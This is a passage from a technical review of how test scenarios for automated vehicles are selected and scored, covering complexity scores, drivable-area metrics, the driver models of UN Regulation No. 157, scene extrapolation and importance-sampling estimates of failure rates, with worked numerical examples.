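A complexity score is useful for testing only if scenarios with higher scores cause trouble more often. To check this, Ponn and colleagues took the 650 scenarios with the lowest scores, the 650 closest to the average and the 650 with the highest. They replaced the recorded ego vehicle with a simple automated driving function that combined adaptive cruise control, lane keeping, emergency braking and lane changes into a free lane. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements.

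These vehicles could not respond to the new ego vehicle, which led to some artificial collisions. For example, if the ego vehicle drove more slowly than the original driver, the car behind could run into it. Ponn and colleagues excluded accidents that the ego vehicle had not caused.

| | Lowest complexity | Average complexity | Highest complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios simulated | 650 | 650 | 650 |
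| Left after exclusions | 645 | 595 | 416 |
| Minimum TTC below 1.5 s | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Accidents caused by the automated vehicle | 2 | 13 | 22 |
| Accidents per 100 remaining scenarios | 0.3 | 2.2 | 5.3 |

The accident rate was about 17 times higher in the most complex scenarios than in the least complex ones. This supports the basic assumption, and the difference between 2 and 22 accidents is too large to be due to chance.

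The difference between the average and highest complexity groups is less certain because the exclusions were so uneven. They removed 5 scenarios from the lowest group, 55 from the average group and 234 from the highest, or 36 per cent of that group. An excluded run ended early in someone else's collision, so nobody knows whether the automated vehicle would have caused one later. Counting those runs as accident-free lowers the rate in the highest group from 5.3 to 3.4 per cent. The average group would then have 13 accidents in 650 runs and the highest group 22, and a difference that large would arise by chance roughly one time in eight.

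The scenarios are also not fully independent. Every vehicle in the recording serves in turn as the ego vehicle, so one dense cluster of traffic can produce several high-scoring scenarios that show almost the same events.

The driving function also limits the result. No accidents occur in the original recordings, but the function caused 37 in the remaining 1,656 runs, so it drove worse than the people it replaced. A better function might fail for different reasons, such as misjudging one unusual manoeuvre in light traffic. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with several differently designed functions to establish that the score suits automated vehicles in general.

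Oddly, accidents outnumber runs with a minimum TTC below 1.5 seconds in two of the groups. Either no run is counted in both rows, or some collisions occurred without a low TTC, as can happen when vehicles touch side by side.

### What the score still takes from the ego vehicle

The abstract describes the evaluation as independent of the test vehicle's performance, but Ponn and colleagues write in their discussion that ignoring the ego vehicle's behaviour "is not 100% possible", because the ego vehicle and the surrounding traffic influence each other. This is also why they started each simulation at the most complex scene.

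Some of the attributes also depend on how the recorded driver drove. The time gap and the time left to brake both vary with that driver's speed and following distance. The number of manoeuvres by the ego vehicle directly records what the driver did, and the program can count them only after the recorded drive ends. Because the weights are nearly equal, these three attributes account for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the total.

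Speed also determines which vehicles the program counts. In Yu's definition, the region around the ego vehicle extends 3.6 seconds of travel ahead and 1.8 seconds behind. At 30 metres per second, that is 108 metres ahead and 54 metres behind. If the driver slows to 20 metres per second, the region shrinks to 72 and 36 metres, and some vehicles may drop out of the calculation. The time gap to a car 30 metres ahead also grows from 1 to 1.5 seconds. Under the formula Yu started from, this lowers the car's contribution to the time-gap attribute from 0.67 to 0.55. A driver can therefore reduce the score by slowing down, without any change in the surrounding traffic.

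This complicates the example of vehicle 1034, whose region at 20 km/h reaches only 20 metres ahead and 10 metres behind. Ponn and colleagues attribute its moderate score partly to its low speed, but drivers at least partly control their speed. On a motorway, 20 km/h usually means congestion, so this driver may have had little choice. In free-flowing traffic, though, a low score could just mean that a careful driver had slowed down in time.

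A driver can also raise the score by following too closely, which leaves a small time gap and little time to brake. The simulation then places the automated vehicle in the same position, although it might never have driven so close to the car ahead. The search for a challenger also depends on the recorded driving, because the program predicts the ego vehicle's path to decide whether anyone is in its way.

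The catalogue therefore still partly reflects how the recorded people drove. Ponn and colleagues consider their score much less dependent on the ego vehicle than a criticality metric, which is plausible because most attributes describe other vehicles, but they do not measure the difference. A team using the score could do so by recalculating it without the attributes that describe the ego vehicle's driving and checking whether the same scenarios still rank highest.

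### Other complexity measures

Some measures cover the conditions that Ponn and colleagues left out. Riedmaier and colleagues describe a complexity index that weights 16 scenario parameters using pairwise comparisons. In a trial with a lane-departure warning system, scenarios with a higher index revealed more errors. Another framework rates the cognitive tasks that a scenario demands, considering the road type and conditions such as fog. Two automated driving platforms performed worse as this rating rose. Because these results involve different systems and definitions of difficulty, they support a general link between difficulty and failure better than they support any one formula.

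However, some measures under this heading depend on performance. For example, Riedmaier and colleagues also list a method that groups scenarios by the trajectories that led to a failure.

*Determining the Tactical Challenge of Scenarios to Efficiently Test Automated Driving Systems* (2024) criticises the practice of building a difficulty score from simple metrics, because someone has to decide how to combine the values from all scenes into a single value and how much weight to give each metric. It cites the 13 expert-weighted metrics of Ponn and colleagues as an example.

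The method of combining scene scores can change the ranking considerably. The version of the score that Yu set out to improve averaged over all scenes, whereas Ponn and colleagues take the maximum. A scenario that scores 0.3 for ten seconds and 0.7 for one second has a maximum of 0.7 but an average of only 0.34. A scenario that stays at 0.4 would rank below it by maximum and above it by average. The maximum seems better suited to finding brief dangerous moments, though it makes the score sensitive to a single badly measured scene.

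### Shrinking the drivable area

Another approach avoids expert weights by measuring how much room the traffic leaves the ego vehicle to maneuver. The drivable area at a given moment is the set of places the ego vehicle could have reached without a collision. The calculation uses the vehicle's starting position and speed, the limits on its acceleration, the shape of the road and the movements of other road users. The program considers every path that meets these conditions and discards positions from which the vehicle could not avoid a collision within the period examined.

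A simplified case with one lane shows how this works. The ego vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake or accelerate at up to 5 metres per second squared. The car ahead holds a speed of 10 metres per second. On a free road, the front of the ego vehicle could be anywhere from 37.5 to 82.5 metres from its starting point after three seconds, a range of 45 metres. A car ahead cuts off part of that range:

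| Gap to the car ahead at the start | Range of positions left after 3 s | Share of the free-road range |
|---|---|---|
| No car ahead | 45 m | 100% |
| 30 m | 22.5 m | 50% |
| 20 m | 12.5 m | 28% |
| 10 m | 2.5 m | 6% |
| Less than 10 m | None | 0% |

These values are the same for every driving function, whether it would have braked early, late or not at all, because the calculation covers everything the vehicle could do.

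*Automatic Generation of Safety-Critical Test Scenarios for Collision Avoidance of Road Vehicles* (Althoff and Lutz, 2018) uses this idea to turn harmless scenarios into difficult ones. The program changes the vehicles' starting positions and speeds until the drivable area is close to a small target value. It estimates how each change affects the area and solves an optimisation problem to find the best combination. If the area disappears, the program backtracks until at least one safe path exists again.

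In one example, a truck and a car approach the ego vehicle on a rural road where construction blocks its lane. After the optimisation, the ego vehicle has to brake hard to let the truck pass and then get through the gap just before the car arrives.

Part of the added difficulty came from the ego vehicle, because the program could also change its starting speed. In the rural example, this speed rose from 18 to 27.5 metres per second. In the simplest example, a single obstacle blocks a straight lane, and the program changed only the ego vehicle's speed, from 20 to 44.8 metres per second (161 km/h). An automated vehicle that chooses its speed sensibly would not approach the obstacle at that speed. The result depends on how fast the vehicle was going before the start, though not on how it performs afterwards.

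Klischat and Althoff, in *Generating Critical Test Scenarios for Automated Vehicles with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2019), kept the ego vehicle's starting state fixed and changed only the other vehicles. For each one, the program can shift its position, change its speed by up to 3 metres per second and alter its acceleration by up to 5 metres per second squared. It searches for the values that minimise

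∫ (A(t) − γ·A₀(t))² dt

over three seconds. A(t) is the drivable area at time t, and A₀(t) is the area without any other traffic. The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the intended difficulty, so a value of 0.2 aims for a fifth of the free-road area. A further condition prevents the other vehicles from colliding with one another.

Unlike falsification, this search involves no driving function, so Klischat and Althoff expect their scenarios to allow a fairer comparison of motion planners.

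They tried the method on an urban intersection with three other vehicles and on a motorway scene with 13. At the intersection, the search produced a car that comes from the left and ignores the ego vehicle's right of way, so the ego vehicle must brake hard or swerve right. The search took 22 minutes of computing for the intersection and more than three hours for the motorway scene.

This independence is limited because the calculation assumes particular vehicle capabilities, here an acceleration limit of 5 metres per second squared and an instant reaction. In the one-lane case, a loaded truck that can brake at only 4 metres per second squared could not avoid a collision from a gap of 10 metres, although the table lists a small range of safe positions. A vehicle that needs half a second to detect the slower car would need a gap of 15 metres, so the calculation would count a gap of 12 metres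 as solvable even though this vehicle could not avoid a collision. To avoid unfair failures, the calculation should include a realistic delay and the vehicle's actual braking ability.

The chosen time span also matters. With a gap of 30 metres, an ego vehicle that never brakes reaches the rear of the slower car after exactly three seconds. Its final position still counts as drivable, although the vehicle is about to crash. A longer span would remove such cases but increase computing time.

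It is also uncertain how well a small drivable area predicts failure. If the only safe response is to brake fully in a straight line, the area may be tiny, but a basic emergency braking system could handle the scenario. A planner might have more trouble with a larger area split into two parts, where it has to choose between overtaking and staying behind. Riedmaier and colleagues note that nobody had checked whether the generated scenarios actually lead to critical situations. Ponn and colleagues did check this for their score, though imperfectly. A similar experiment for the drivable area would run several planners through scenarios with different values of γ and count the collisions.

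### Fixing the other vehicles' behaviour in advance

If the other vehicles follow fixed paths, they can run into an ego vehicle that drives differently from what the scenario's designers expected. Such collisions accounted for many of the exclusions in the experiment by Ponn and colleagues, and the problem is widespread. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* cites a method that produced 1,109 accidents with vehicles moving at constant speed, and those vehicles were at fault in all of them. Letting the other vehicles react does not necessarily solve the problem. With one tool that does this, they were still at fault in 151 of 192 accidents.

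The paper's solution is to test "adverse" scenarios, in which the ego vehicle has to give way. The other vehicles must obey the traffic rules but have no duty to adapt to the ego vehicle, so testers can set those vehicles' movements in advance without knowing how the ego vehicle will drive. A collision is normally the ego vehicle's fault.

The paper also ranks these scenarios without using the vehicle's performance. One scenario is more critical than another if every safe way of driving through it would also be safe in the other, but not the reverse. For simple merges and crossings, testers can calculate the hardest scenario that a vehicle could still handle. In the hardest merge, a car on the main road approaches at the speed limit and another vehicle is stopped beyond the merge point.

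Suppose the ego vehicle is 20 metres from the merge point at 10 metres per second. It can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and brake at 5, and the limit on the main road is 20 metres per second. Ignoring the lengths of the vehicles, the calculation goes as follows:

- **The arriving car.** At full acceleration, the ego vehicle needs 1.7 seconds to reach the merge point. The arriving car covers 34 metres in that time, so it must start at least that far away.
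- **The stationary vehicle.** By then, the ego vehicle is travelling at 13.4 metres per second and needs 18 metres to stop. The stationary vehicle must be at least 18 metres beyond the merge point.
- **The alternative of waiting.** The ego vehicle can stop within 10 metres, so it can always brake before the merge point instead.

The hardest case in which the ego vehicle can still merge first has the arriving car at 34 metres and the stationary vehicle at 18 metres. If the arriving car starts more than 40 metres away, the ego vehicle merges first without changing its speed. The paper calls such a test irrelevant, because a careless vehicle would also merge first.

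The calculation still uses the vehicle's acceleration and braking limits, so the way the vehicle drives can still affect which scenario is chosen. Developers can supply these limits, or testers can estimate them from experiments. If the driving software deliberately accelerates gently, an experiment may record a limit of 1 metre per second squared instead of 2. The hardest merge then has the arriving car at about 37 metres instead of 34, so the cautious software gets an easier test. Using the vehicle's physical limits would avoid this.

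The approach also leaves out many important scenarios. In an ordinary motorway cut-in, the ego vehicle has priority over the car changing lanes, so the scenario is not adverse. The exact calculation covers only one conflict at a time, with one arriving vehicle and one vehicle ahead.

Even a sound ranking by difficulty does not predict which scenarios a particular vehicle will fail. In the paper's tests of eight openly available autopilots, some passed a harder scenario but failed an easier one of the same kind. This happened to Apollo, which has separate modules for the different parts of the driving task, in 3.9 per cent of its lane-change tests. It also happened to all four autopilots that rely on end-to-end AI, at rates between 1.7 and 7.3 per cent in the types of scenario affected. A test set of only the hardest scenarios would have missed these failures, even though no vehicle's performance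 had influenced the selection.

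## Scoring a scenario with reference drivers

Methods based on complexity scores or drivable areas rate a scenario without specifying a particular driver. Other methods use a reference driver in place of the system under test. This reference may be as simple as a limit on how hard vehicles can brake or as detailed as a set of simulated drivers with different habits. A more detailed reference can produce more realistic scores, but those scores also depend more on its designers' choices.

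### Physical limits

Tyre grip limits how hard any vehicle can brake, accelerate or steer. Worst time to collision needs no other assumption about the drivers. It is the shortest time in which two road users could collide if both moved in the worst possible way. In the version that Wang, Popp and Winner (2022) give in *Acceleration-Based Collision Criticality Metric for Holistic Online Safety Assessment in Automated Driving*, each vehicle is a circle, and the metric is the smallest time t for which

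½·a₁·t² + r₁ + ½·a₂·t² + r₂ ≥ d

Here a₁ and a₂ are the vehicles' maximum accelerations, r₁ and r₂ are the radii of the circles, and d is the distance between the circles' centres at time t, assuming both vehicles keep their speed and direction.

Suppose the ego vehicle is closing at 10 metres per second on a car 30 metres ahead, and both can accelerate or brake at 8 metres per second squared. Time to collision is 3 seconds, but worst time to collision is only 1.4 seconds. For two cars driving side by side at the same speed, 1.5 metres apart, worst time to collision is about 0.4 seconds. By this metric, ordinary overtaking is therefore more critical than the cut-in. Wang and colleagues conclude that the metric usually overestimates criticality but is suitable for filtering out irrelevant data. If even the worst behaviour could not cause a collision for ten seconds, engineers can safely discard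 the scene, but they need another way to rank the scenes that remain.

Required deceleration, the "required braking" calculated for the first cut-in, gives a more useful ranking. For a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a gap of 30 metres, it is 10² / (2 × 30) = 1.67 metres per second squared. Engineers have to calculate it at a fixed moment, such as when the other car crosses the lane marking. If they use the highest value from the whole run, a driver's late reaction raises the score, as it did for the two vehicles compared earlier.

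Even at a fixed moment, the result depends on how the ego vehicle was driving beforehand:

| State when the other car crosses the marking | Gap | Closing speed | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 m | 10 m/s | 1.67 m/s² |
| Ego vehicle 5 m/s slower | 30 m | 5 m/s | 0.42 m/s² |
| Ego vehicle 5 m/s faster | 30 m | 15 m/s | 3.75 m/s² |
| Ego vehicle 10 m further forward | 20 m | 10 m/s | 2.50 m/s² |

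A cautious driver who had slowed by 5 metres per second would have cut the score by three quarters. Required deceleration therefore does not depend on the driver's reaction, but it still depends on the driver's earlier choices.

It also does not account for grip or steering. The brake threat number accounts for grip by dividing the required deceleration by the available deceleration. In the original example, it is 0.21 on a dry road that allows 8 metres per second squared, but above 1 on ice that allows only 1.5, where braking alone cannot prevent the collision. To include steering, Wang and colleagues calculate the acceleration each possible manoeuvre needs and take the smallest. If both cars are 1.8 metres wide and directly in line, the ego vehicle has to move 1.8 metres sideways within 3 seconds. That takes a lateral acceleration of only 0.4 metres per second squared, so the cut-in is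 much less critical if the next lane is free.

### The least demanding way out

Junietz (2019), in *Microscopic and Macroscopic Risk Metrics for the Safety Validation of Automated Driving*, developed this idea into a search over whole paths. For each scene, an optimiser takes the recorded movements of the other road users as given and varies the ego vehicle's acceleration and steering to find the least demanding path that avoids a collision. The difficulty of this path is the Trajectory Criticality Index, where 100 per cent means that a collision is unavoidable.

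An earlier version of the index, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, is the smallest achievable value of

Σ [ w₁·Rₓ + w₂·Rᵧ² + (w₃·aₓ² + w₄·aᵧ²) / (μ·g)² ]

summed over the time steps of the path. The last term compares the accelerations along and across the road, aₓ and aᵧ, with the available grip, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity. Rₓ increases when the ego vehicle follows another too closely, and Rᵧ when it moves away from the position with the most room on either side. The four w values are weights. In the dissertation, Junietz combines the required acceleration with two other demands, namely how quickly the driver must react and how precisely the driver must steer.

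Junietz tested existing metrics on simple scenes that a good metric should rank correctly. In one pair, the ego vehicle approaches a stationary car, and the neighbouring lane is free in one scene and blocked in the other. The time to collision (TTC) is the same in both, although the driver can swerve in only one. None of the conventional metrics passed this test, but the new index did.

On the highD motorway recordings, the highest index was 38 per cent, for a car overtaking with a speed difference of only 18 km/h. The fourth highest was 34 per cent, for a driver who approached another vehicle with a speed difference of 63 km/h, then braked and swerved to avoid it. The order depends on the weights. When Junietz gave steering precision more weight, a different scene, in which a car overtook a truck, came first.

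The weights should reflect driving skill, which the researcher has to assume. Junietz used human abilities, based on studies such as one that found a median braking reaction time of 0.86 seconds, but expects machines' reaction times to differ greatly from humans'. A scene that leaves one second to react is difficult for many people but may be easy for an automated vehicle. The entry *Trajectory Criticality Index (TCI)* in an online catalogue of criticality metrics rates the index's validity as high, based on an expert assessment of four scenarios, but adds that it depends on the cost function and constraints.

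The recorded driver still has some influence on the score. A driver who brakes late passes through more difficult scenes, so the worst index over the drive is higher. Replaying the other vehicles' recorded movements is also realistic only for a short time, because their drivers might have responded differently to another path.

### The driver models in UN Regulation No. 157

A path optimiser finds the best possible response, but a regulator may want to know what a good human driver would have achieved. *UN Regulation No. 157*, issued by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems and requires that they not cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. It defines "preventable" by the simulated performance of a "competent and careful" human driver in cut-ins, cut-outs (where the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals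 an obstacle) and sudden braking by the car ahead.

It offers two driver models as guidance. For a cut-in, they work as follows:

| | Performance model 1 | Performance model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the cut-in when | The other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | The other car's sideways movement could lead to a collision and the gap is too small |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to perceive the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
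| Further condition | TTC below 2 s | None |
| Braking | Reaches 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) within 0.6 s | Up to 4 m/s² as a precaution, up to 6 m/s² if a collision is imminent |

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second, the other car at 20, and the gap is 30 metres when the other car leaves the central zone of its lane. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres during Model 1's delay. TTC is then 1.85 seconds, so the model brakes, and the gap shrinks by another 9.5 metres before the ego vehicle slows to the other car's speed. The remaining gap is 9 metres, so the model avoids the collision and this cut-in is preventable.

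Model 2 calculates a safe distance from both speeds, which here comes to about 110 metres including a 2-metre margin. At a gap of 30 metres it therefore brakes at its full precautionary rate of 4 metres per second squared. It can brake even at a gap of 100 metres. If both cars are 4.5 metres long and the sideways distance between them is 1.7 metres, a drift of 0.16 metres per second towards the ego vehicle's lane is enough to trigger gentle braking of about 1 metre per second squared. A human driver might well regard such a drift as normal.

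Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared both models with real drivers in 38 cut-in near-crashes from a large US study. They reconstructed each event from video and radar, removed the driver's evasive braking and let one of the models control the ego vehicle. The other car always followed its original path. When the ego vehicle did not react, 24 of the 38 events ended in a collision.

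| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which the model braked | 34 | 38 |
| Typical timing compared with the human driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Collisions | 3 | 0 |

All three collisions happened when the other car moved sideways quickly, because such a car gets further into the lane during model 1's fixed delay. With a lane 3.5 metres wide and a car 1.8 metres wide, the side of the car is still 0.475 metres from the lane marking when model 1 detects the cut-in. By the end of the delay, the car is 0.1 metres over the marking if it moves sideways at 0.5 metres per second, and 1.25 metres over at 1.5 metres per second. Model 2's weakness is reacting too early. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human driver, and once it reacted to a car that was still two lanes away.

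Model 1 classifies the three collisions as unpreventable and model 2 classifies them as preventable, and the real drivers did prevent them. If the model is too lenient, a system can pass despite a collision that an ordinary driver would have avoided, while an overly cautious model can set a standard that a competent human could not meet.

The near-crashes are themselves a selected sample. The US study found them mainly through triggers such as hard braking, so it probably missed drivers who noticed the danger early and slowed gently. Olleja and colleagues also left out drivers who swerved, because the models can only brake. They think the sample represents average or somewhat less safe drivers, which makes model 1's late braking look worse. But the sample contains no crashes, so any collision by a model counts against it, even where the human driver avoided one only by luck.

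Other researchers have tried to refine the division into preventable and unpreventable collisions. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses simulations to estimate the probability that a skilled and attentive driver cannot avoid a collision. A probability describes borderline cases better than a yes-or-no answer, but the paper leaves the question of whether its driver model is appropriate to future work. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) examined how to parameterize the regulation's three scenario types. The effect of the parameterization depended on the driver model and the test criteria, so engineers cannot choose it separately from the reference driver.

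### Copies of the ego vehicle in the next lanes

Both UN models stay in their lane and can only brake. *Criticality Assessment Method for Automated Driving Systems by Introducing Fictive Vehicles* (2022), from Graz University of Technology, also covers the neighbouring lanes. Its program places an imaginary copy of the ego vehicle in each adjacent lane if there is room, then calculates how much time remains before each vehicle must brake to avoid the traffic ahead. For the real ego vehicle, it also calculates the time left to steer and uses the longer of the two times.

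The program converts these times into four levels of criticality. It averages the ego vehicle's level with that of each copy, rounds up to a whole level and keeps the lower result. In one simulated scene, the ego vehicle's lane was at level 4 and the left lane at level 2, so the overall level was 3. When the researchers added a vehicle close behind the copy in the left lane, steering was no longer an option and the overall level rose to 4.

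This prevents a scene from scoring high just because the ego vehicle is in the worst lane. But the copies are a less independent standard than the UN models, because they have the same speed and position along the road as the original. If the ego vehicle approaches a queue too fast, so do its copies. The calculation uses assumed braking and steering limits and does not run the driving function, so a late reaction affects the score only through its effect on the vehicle's state. The published demonstration consists of two simulated motorway scenes in which the ego vehicle is set not to brake. It shows that the calculation works, but not that the levels predict failures.

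### Measuring from every vehicle

A scene can look harmless from one car and dangerous from another. *Fingerprint of a Traffic Scene* (2022) therefore calculates criticality metrics for each road user and combines them into one value per metric, for example by taking the maximum. It scales each value to between 0 and 1 and plots all the metrics on a spider chart, with one axis for each. The shape of the chart is the scene's "fingerprint", and its area is an overall score.

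In the paper's examples, a dense merging scene scored 0.97, a busy intersection 0.70, a roundabout 0.31 and a quiet moment at the same intersection 0.08. The shape also shows the kind of conflict. For instance, the merging scene has no values on the axes for crossing traffic because no paths cross there.

The area is a questionable score because it depends on the order of the axes. If a chart has four axes with values of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the area is 0.5 when the two 1s are adjacent and 0 when they are opposite each other. Engineers would have to fix the order in advance or combine the values differently.

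The paper also compared two of its metrics with two conventional ones, TTC and post-encroachment time. At intersections, a metric based mainly on differences in speed flagged 86 per cent of the scenes that the conventional metrics marked as critical, but cleared only 29 per cent of the others. At the roundabout, it flagged 5 per cent and cleared 97 per cent. According to the paper, the conventional metrics are not a reliable standard for all scenes, so these figures measure agreement rather than accuracy.

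Calculating metrics for every vehicle removes the need to choose an ego vehicle. However, the score still depends on how people drove, because every position and speed comes from the recording. Taking the maximum across vehicles can even increase this dependence, since one careless driver anywhere in the scene can raise the score.

### Simulating many futures from one scene

Part of the same research group went further and replaced what happened after the recorded moment. Zipfl, Schütt and Zöllner (2024), in *Scene-Extrapolation*, start from a single "seed scene" and simulate many ways in which it could continue:

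1. The program loads the road map and the position, direction and speed of every vehicle, along with the previous second of movement.
2. It assigns each vehicle one of six behaviour models at random, with equal probability.
3. It simulates the next three seconds. The models that can respond to other vehicles update their plans as the scene develops.
4. It calculates criticality metrics between the vehicles, without treating any of them as the ego vehicle.
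5. It assigns new models at random and repeats the simulation from the same scene.
6. It combines the results into a distribution for each metric, which shows how often the scene becomes critical.

Two of the six behaviour models, a standard driver and a risky driver, are based on the Intelligent Driver Model. A third keeps a constant speed, and a fourth brakes abruptly at 5 metres per second squared. The other two are neural networks trained to imitate recorded drivers.

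The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of vehicles. Five vehicles with six possible models each give 6⁵ = 7,776 futures, and 11 vehicles, the average in the dataset, give about 360 million. At the reported half a second per run, simulating every future would take more than an hour for five vehicles and almost six years for 11. Zipfl and colleagues ran all 7,776 futures for one scene, compared the result with random samples of different sizes, and chose 385 runs for the rest of the study.

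The number 385 comes from the standard formula for estimating a proportion to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence:

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

A sample of 385 runs is enough to distinguish a scene that becomes critical in 40 per cent of its futures from one that does so in 10 per cent, but too small to find rare dangers reliably. If a particular future occurs once in 1,000 runs, all 385 will miss it with probability 0.999³⁸⁵, or about 68 per cent. A collision can easily be this rare. For example, one that requires four particular vehicles each to have one particular model occurs on average once in 1,296 runs. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 future, engineers need about 3,000 runs, which would take 25 minutes per scene.

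Zipfl and colleagues show detailed results for two seed scenes, a roundabout and a motorway entrance. The recorded outcome was not always representative of what could have happened. Its criticality fell at seemingly arbitrary points in the distributions, and some metrics that could not be calculated for the recording could be calculated for some of the simulated futures. This supports the main argument for the method, that one recorded drive is a poor basis for judging a scene, but two examples are too few to establish how often a recorded outcome is unrepresentative.

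The choice of metric still matters. At the roundabout, every simulated future counted as critical when measured by worst time to collision, even with a threshold of only 0.26 seconds. The motorway entrance looked more critical when measured by distance, partly because merging cars often travel side by side.

The distributions also do not show how often something would happen in real traffic. Because all six models are equally likely, about 60 per cent of the futures with five vehicles, and 87 per cent of those with 11, contain at least one vehicle that brakes abruptly whatever the traffic is doing. Engineers who want to account for exposure would have to assign realistic probabilities to the models.

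Three seconds is also short. A vehicle closing at 10 metres per second on a car 40 metres ahead would not hit it in that time even if it never braked. The recorded drivers still influence the result through their speeds and positions in the seed scene and through the neural networks, which learned from the same dataset.

### Who chooses the reference driver?

The main objection to all these methods is that the choice of reference driver decides which scenarios count as critical. The table shows how large this effect can be at a closing speed of 10 metres per second. It gives the smallest gap, measured when the cut-in first becomes noticeable, at which each driver can still avoid a collision by braking.

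| Reference driver | Smallest gap |
|---|---|
| Brakes at 8 m/s² without any delay | 6.3 m |
| Reacts after 0.5 s and brakes at 8 m/s² | 11.3 m |
| Performance model 1 in the UN regulation | 21.0 m |
| Reacts after 1.5 s and brakes at 4 m/s² | 27.5 m |

A cut-in at 15 metres is avoidable for the first two drivers but not for the others. If a team uses model 1 to discard unavoidable scenarios, it will never test whether its system can handle this one, although a quick-reacting automated vehicle could. According to the regulation, automated systems may be able to prevent some collisions that it classifies as unpreventable.

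One reply is that this dependence does less harm than circular selection. A published reference driver stays the same when developers change their software, every system faces the same scenarios, and outsiders can repeat the calculation. The selection may still be biased, but the bias no longer comes from the system under test.

That reply is weaker if the system resembles the reference driver. Two of the six models used by Zipfl and colleagues are based on the Intelligent Driver Model, and so are some of the driving functions that researchers test. Such a function may share the reference driver's blind spots, and the selection would then tend to leave out the scenarios that expose them.

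Researchers can also check reference drivers against real drivers, as Olleja and colleagues did. Their results suggest that the UN models need improvement, but also show that such a check is feasible. They recommend comparing the timing of braking as well as the number of collisions, and using both crashes and near-crashes. A model that passed would be a credible standard for human driving, but not necessarily for finding situations that are difficult for automated vehicles.

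A third reply is to vary the reference driver and see which scenarios remain critical. Junietz recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis wherever a parameter is arbitrary. For scene extrapolation, a team could repeat the simulations without the model that brakes abruptly, or with different reaction times, and compare the rankings. Zipfl and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the behaviour models directly affects their results. In some of their runs, a vehicle controlled by one of the neural networks left its lane and never returned to the road.

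Agreement between reference drivers is reassuring only if they differ in relevant ways. The two UN models can both classify a collision as unpreventable because neither can steer. A more direct check would be to run several driving functions through scenes with high and low scores and count the failures, as Ponn and colleagues did with one function for their complexity score. Zipfl and colleagues deliberately left out any driving function under test, to describe the scene independently of a specific vehicle. Their experiments therefore do not show whether automated vehicles fail more often in the scenes rated as critical.

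## Searching with a surrogate vehicle and correcting the estimate

When a program searches for critical scenarios, the reference driver is a surrogate model, a driving model that stands in for the system under test. It may be a generic model or one that takes less computation to run. Any reference driver flags some scenarios that the system handles easily and overlooks others in which it fails. Testers can still estimate how often the system would fail on the road if they weight the results to correct for the selection.

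### Weighting each failure

Let x be one concrete scenario, such as a cut-in with a particular gap and closing speed. Its exposure p(x) is the probability that a cut-in in real traffic has these values, and f(x) is the probability that the system under test fails in it. The overall failure rate is the sum over all possible cut-ins:

μ = Σ p(x) · f(x)

Random sampling from traffic would spend most of the tests on harmless cut-ins. Importance sampling draws them from a different distribution, q(x), which favours dangerous ones. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

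μ = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · f(x)

In this form, μ is an average over scenarios drawn from q, in which each failure has the weight p(x)/q(x). After n tests, the estimate is

(1/n) · Σ yᵢ · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 if the system failed in test i and 0 if it passed. If the selection draws a certain cut-in 50 times as often as traffic produces it, a failure there counts as one fiftieth of a failure.

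The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would equal the true rate on average if testers repeated the whole campaign many times. This holds however they chose q, whether from a criticality metric, a poor surrogate or guesswork, as long as every scenario in which the system could fail has some chance of selection. Weighting cannot account for failures in scenarios that could never be selected. Because nobody knows in advance where the system fails, the safe rule is to give every scenario that occurs in traffic some chance of selection.

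### A worked example

Suppose a surrogate flags a group of cut-ins that makes up 1 per cent of exposure. The system under test fails in 10 per cent of these and in 0.1 per cent of the rest. The true failure rate is 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.199%. The flagged group contributes 0.1 percentage points of that rate, so a team that tested only this group would miss about half the failures, even with perfect weights.

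The team therefore splits 1,000 tests equally between the two groups. A failure in the flagged group has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a failure in the rest has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. On average, the team will see 50 failures in the flagged group and half a failure in the rest, which gives (50 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 1.98)/1,000, or 0.199 per cent. The bias has gone, but the standard error is

√(0.01² × 0.1 × 0.9/500 + 0.99² × 0.001 × 0.999/500) ≈ 0.0014

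or 0.14 percentage points. Drawing all 1,000 tests at random from traffic gives the same 0.14. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the rest, which now receives only half the tests. Even the best possible split, with about 90 tests for the flagged group, would only reduce the standard error to 0.11.

The result is different if the rest fail only 0.001 per cent of the time:

| | Rest fail 0.1% of the time | Rest fail 0.001% of the time |
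|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 0.199% | 0.101% |
| Share of failures in the flagged group | 50% | 99% |
| Standard error, random sampling | 0.14 points | 0.10 points |
| Standard error, equal split | 0.14 points | 0.02 points |

In the second case, random sampling would need about 27,000 tests to match the precision of the 1,000 selected ones. Selection saves tests only if the flagged group contains nearly all the failures, and testers cannot be sure of that beforehand.

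In the first case, the tests in the rest produce half a failure on average. About 61 per cent of campaigns therefore find no failure there and give an estimate near 0.10 per cent, while about 30 per cent find one and give an estimate of roughly 0.30 per cent. Hardly any campaign gives an estimate near the true value of 0.199 per cent. A team that finds no failure in the rest would also calculate a standard error of only 0.013 percentage points, because tests without failures add nothing to the calculated variance. Yet 500 tests without a failure show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate in the rest is below about 0.6 per cent.

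### Testing scenario libraries

Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I*, turned importance sampling into a general procedure for choosing test scenarios. They define the value of a scenario as

V(x) = P(S|x) · p(x)

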